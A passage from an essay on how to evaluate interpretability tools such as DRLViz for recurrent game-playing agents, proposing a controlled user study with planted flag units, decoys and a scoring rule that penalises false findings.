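The designers of these tools can reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not prove them. Strobelt and colleagues say that LSTMVis provides clues for further analysis. A hypothesis can be valuable even if most turn out to be wrong, as long as testing each one takes little effort. Subramonyam and Hullman accept much of this. They see nothing wrong with building a tool to explore a problem and reporting the lessons, as long as the case studies support the conclusions.

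Exploration can reveal unexpected faults, such as the overshooting ball. The network's developer didn't expect the starting position to have an effect, so nobody would have tested for one. An experiment in which participants looked for faults from a fixed list could have missed this ability, which is the tool's main strength.

Researchers still need to evaluate an exploratory tool, but they should measure how well it helps developers produce hypotheses. Suppose developers using DRLViz form ten hypotheses in an hour, one of which is right, while developers using videos and printed values form four, two of which are right. The older method would be better, because it gives developers more correct hypotheses and fewer to check.

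The shortage of experts is a more serious problem. Few people train game-playing agents with recurrent memories, and those who do have little time for studies. Researchers can learn more from each expert by having them work on several networks, some with the tool and some without. They can also publish more about the sessions they already run, without recruiting more participants. Subramonyam and Hullman recommend reporting how long people took to learn the tool, what confused them, where they failed, and how long the designers searched for the published examples.

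### Analysis without a display

A language model that can write and run code could do some of this work without a display. Eidt and Feldhus trace the development from models that describe single units to agents that design whole interpretability experiments. Tigges and colleagues' AI agents, for example, described far more units of a large language model than a person could examine by hand.

For a small agent like the one in DRLViz, an ordinary script can do much of the search without a language model. Expert 3 wanted to sort units by how closely they follow an event, and a script can make that comparison for every unit and every record in the simulator. With 128 units and six records, the script makes 768 comparisons, of which about 38 could match by chance at the 5% level, so it should repeat the promising ones on new episodes. A language model could then propose an explanation for a match,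 mask the unit and run the game again.

This kind of search is limited to what someone has recorded. The simulator had no record for "the agent is in a dead end", which Expert 1 discovered by eye. An AI agent that can watch video might notice it too. But a person would still have to decide whether to believe the result, and people can trust a fluent explanation too much, just as they can an attractive chart. Participants in ELIA's study wanted more automated guidance, which makes its accuracy more important.

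### A study that would answer the question

To compare the alternatives fairly, researchers need networks whose contents they know. Rastermap's designers took this approach by shuffling simulated neurons whose order they knew, and Kaur and colleagues took it by using data with known faults. For activation matrices, researchers could plant flag units that feed their output back into themselves, like the one in the toy network with the key.

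Some planted flags should influence the agent's actions. Others should be decoys, which record an event but have no connections to the rest of the network. A developer who says the agent relies on a decoy has made a measurable mistake. Some networks should contain no planted flags, so that the study can measure how often people report them anyway.

Training may create real flags elsewhere in the network that the researchers don't know about. To handle this, they can fill the remaining rows in half the matrices with smooth random series, so that any other pattern is certainly false. In the other half, they can use a trained network and check each unexpected claim by masking the unit and running new episodes.

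The study would compare four conditions:

| Condition | What is available |
|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Video, routes and action probabilities |
| Plain plots | The same, plus the simulator's records and a line plot of any chosen units |
| Full tool | The same, plus the heat map, reordering, brushing and the lasso |
| Automated analysis | The same recordings, given to a language model that can run code |

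The comparison between plain plots and the full tool is the most important, because it isolates the interactive features. Participants would need equal training in both, and enough that the less familiar display is not at a disadvantage. The behaviour-only group can't name units, but it can compete in diagnosing faults, since He and colleagues found faults from behaviour alone.

Scoring must count false findings as well as correct ones. Suppose a network has six planted flags. One developer makes five claims, four of them right, and another makes 20 claims, five of them right. The second developer found more flags, but someone now has to check 20 claims. If each correct finding saves three hours of work and each check takes one hour, the net benefit is

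3 × (correct claims) − 1 × (all claims).

The first developer saves 12 − 5 = 7 hours, and the second loses 20 − 15 = 5 hours. The researchers should set these weights before the study starts, since different weights can change the winner.

Such a study could be small. Each participant could examine some networks with plain plots and others with the full tool, in random order, so that everyone serves as their own comparison. If the full tool helps people find one more flag out of six on average, and the gain has a standard deviation of 1.5 across people, about 20 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. ELIA's study had 18. With only three participants, all three would do better with a useless tool by chance one time in eight.

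A second stage could test whether the findings lead to better models. The researchers would train agents with a deliberate gap in their experience, such as never starting in a dead end. Each participant would have an hour to study an agent and propose one change to its training. The researchers would apply each change using the same number of training steps, repeat each run with several random seeds and test the agents in new mazes. They should also give some agents the same amount of extra training without any change, because practice alone may close the gap.
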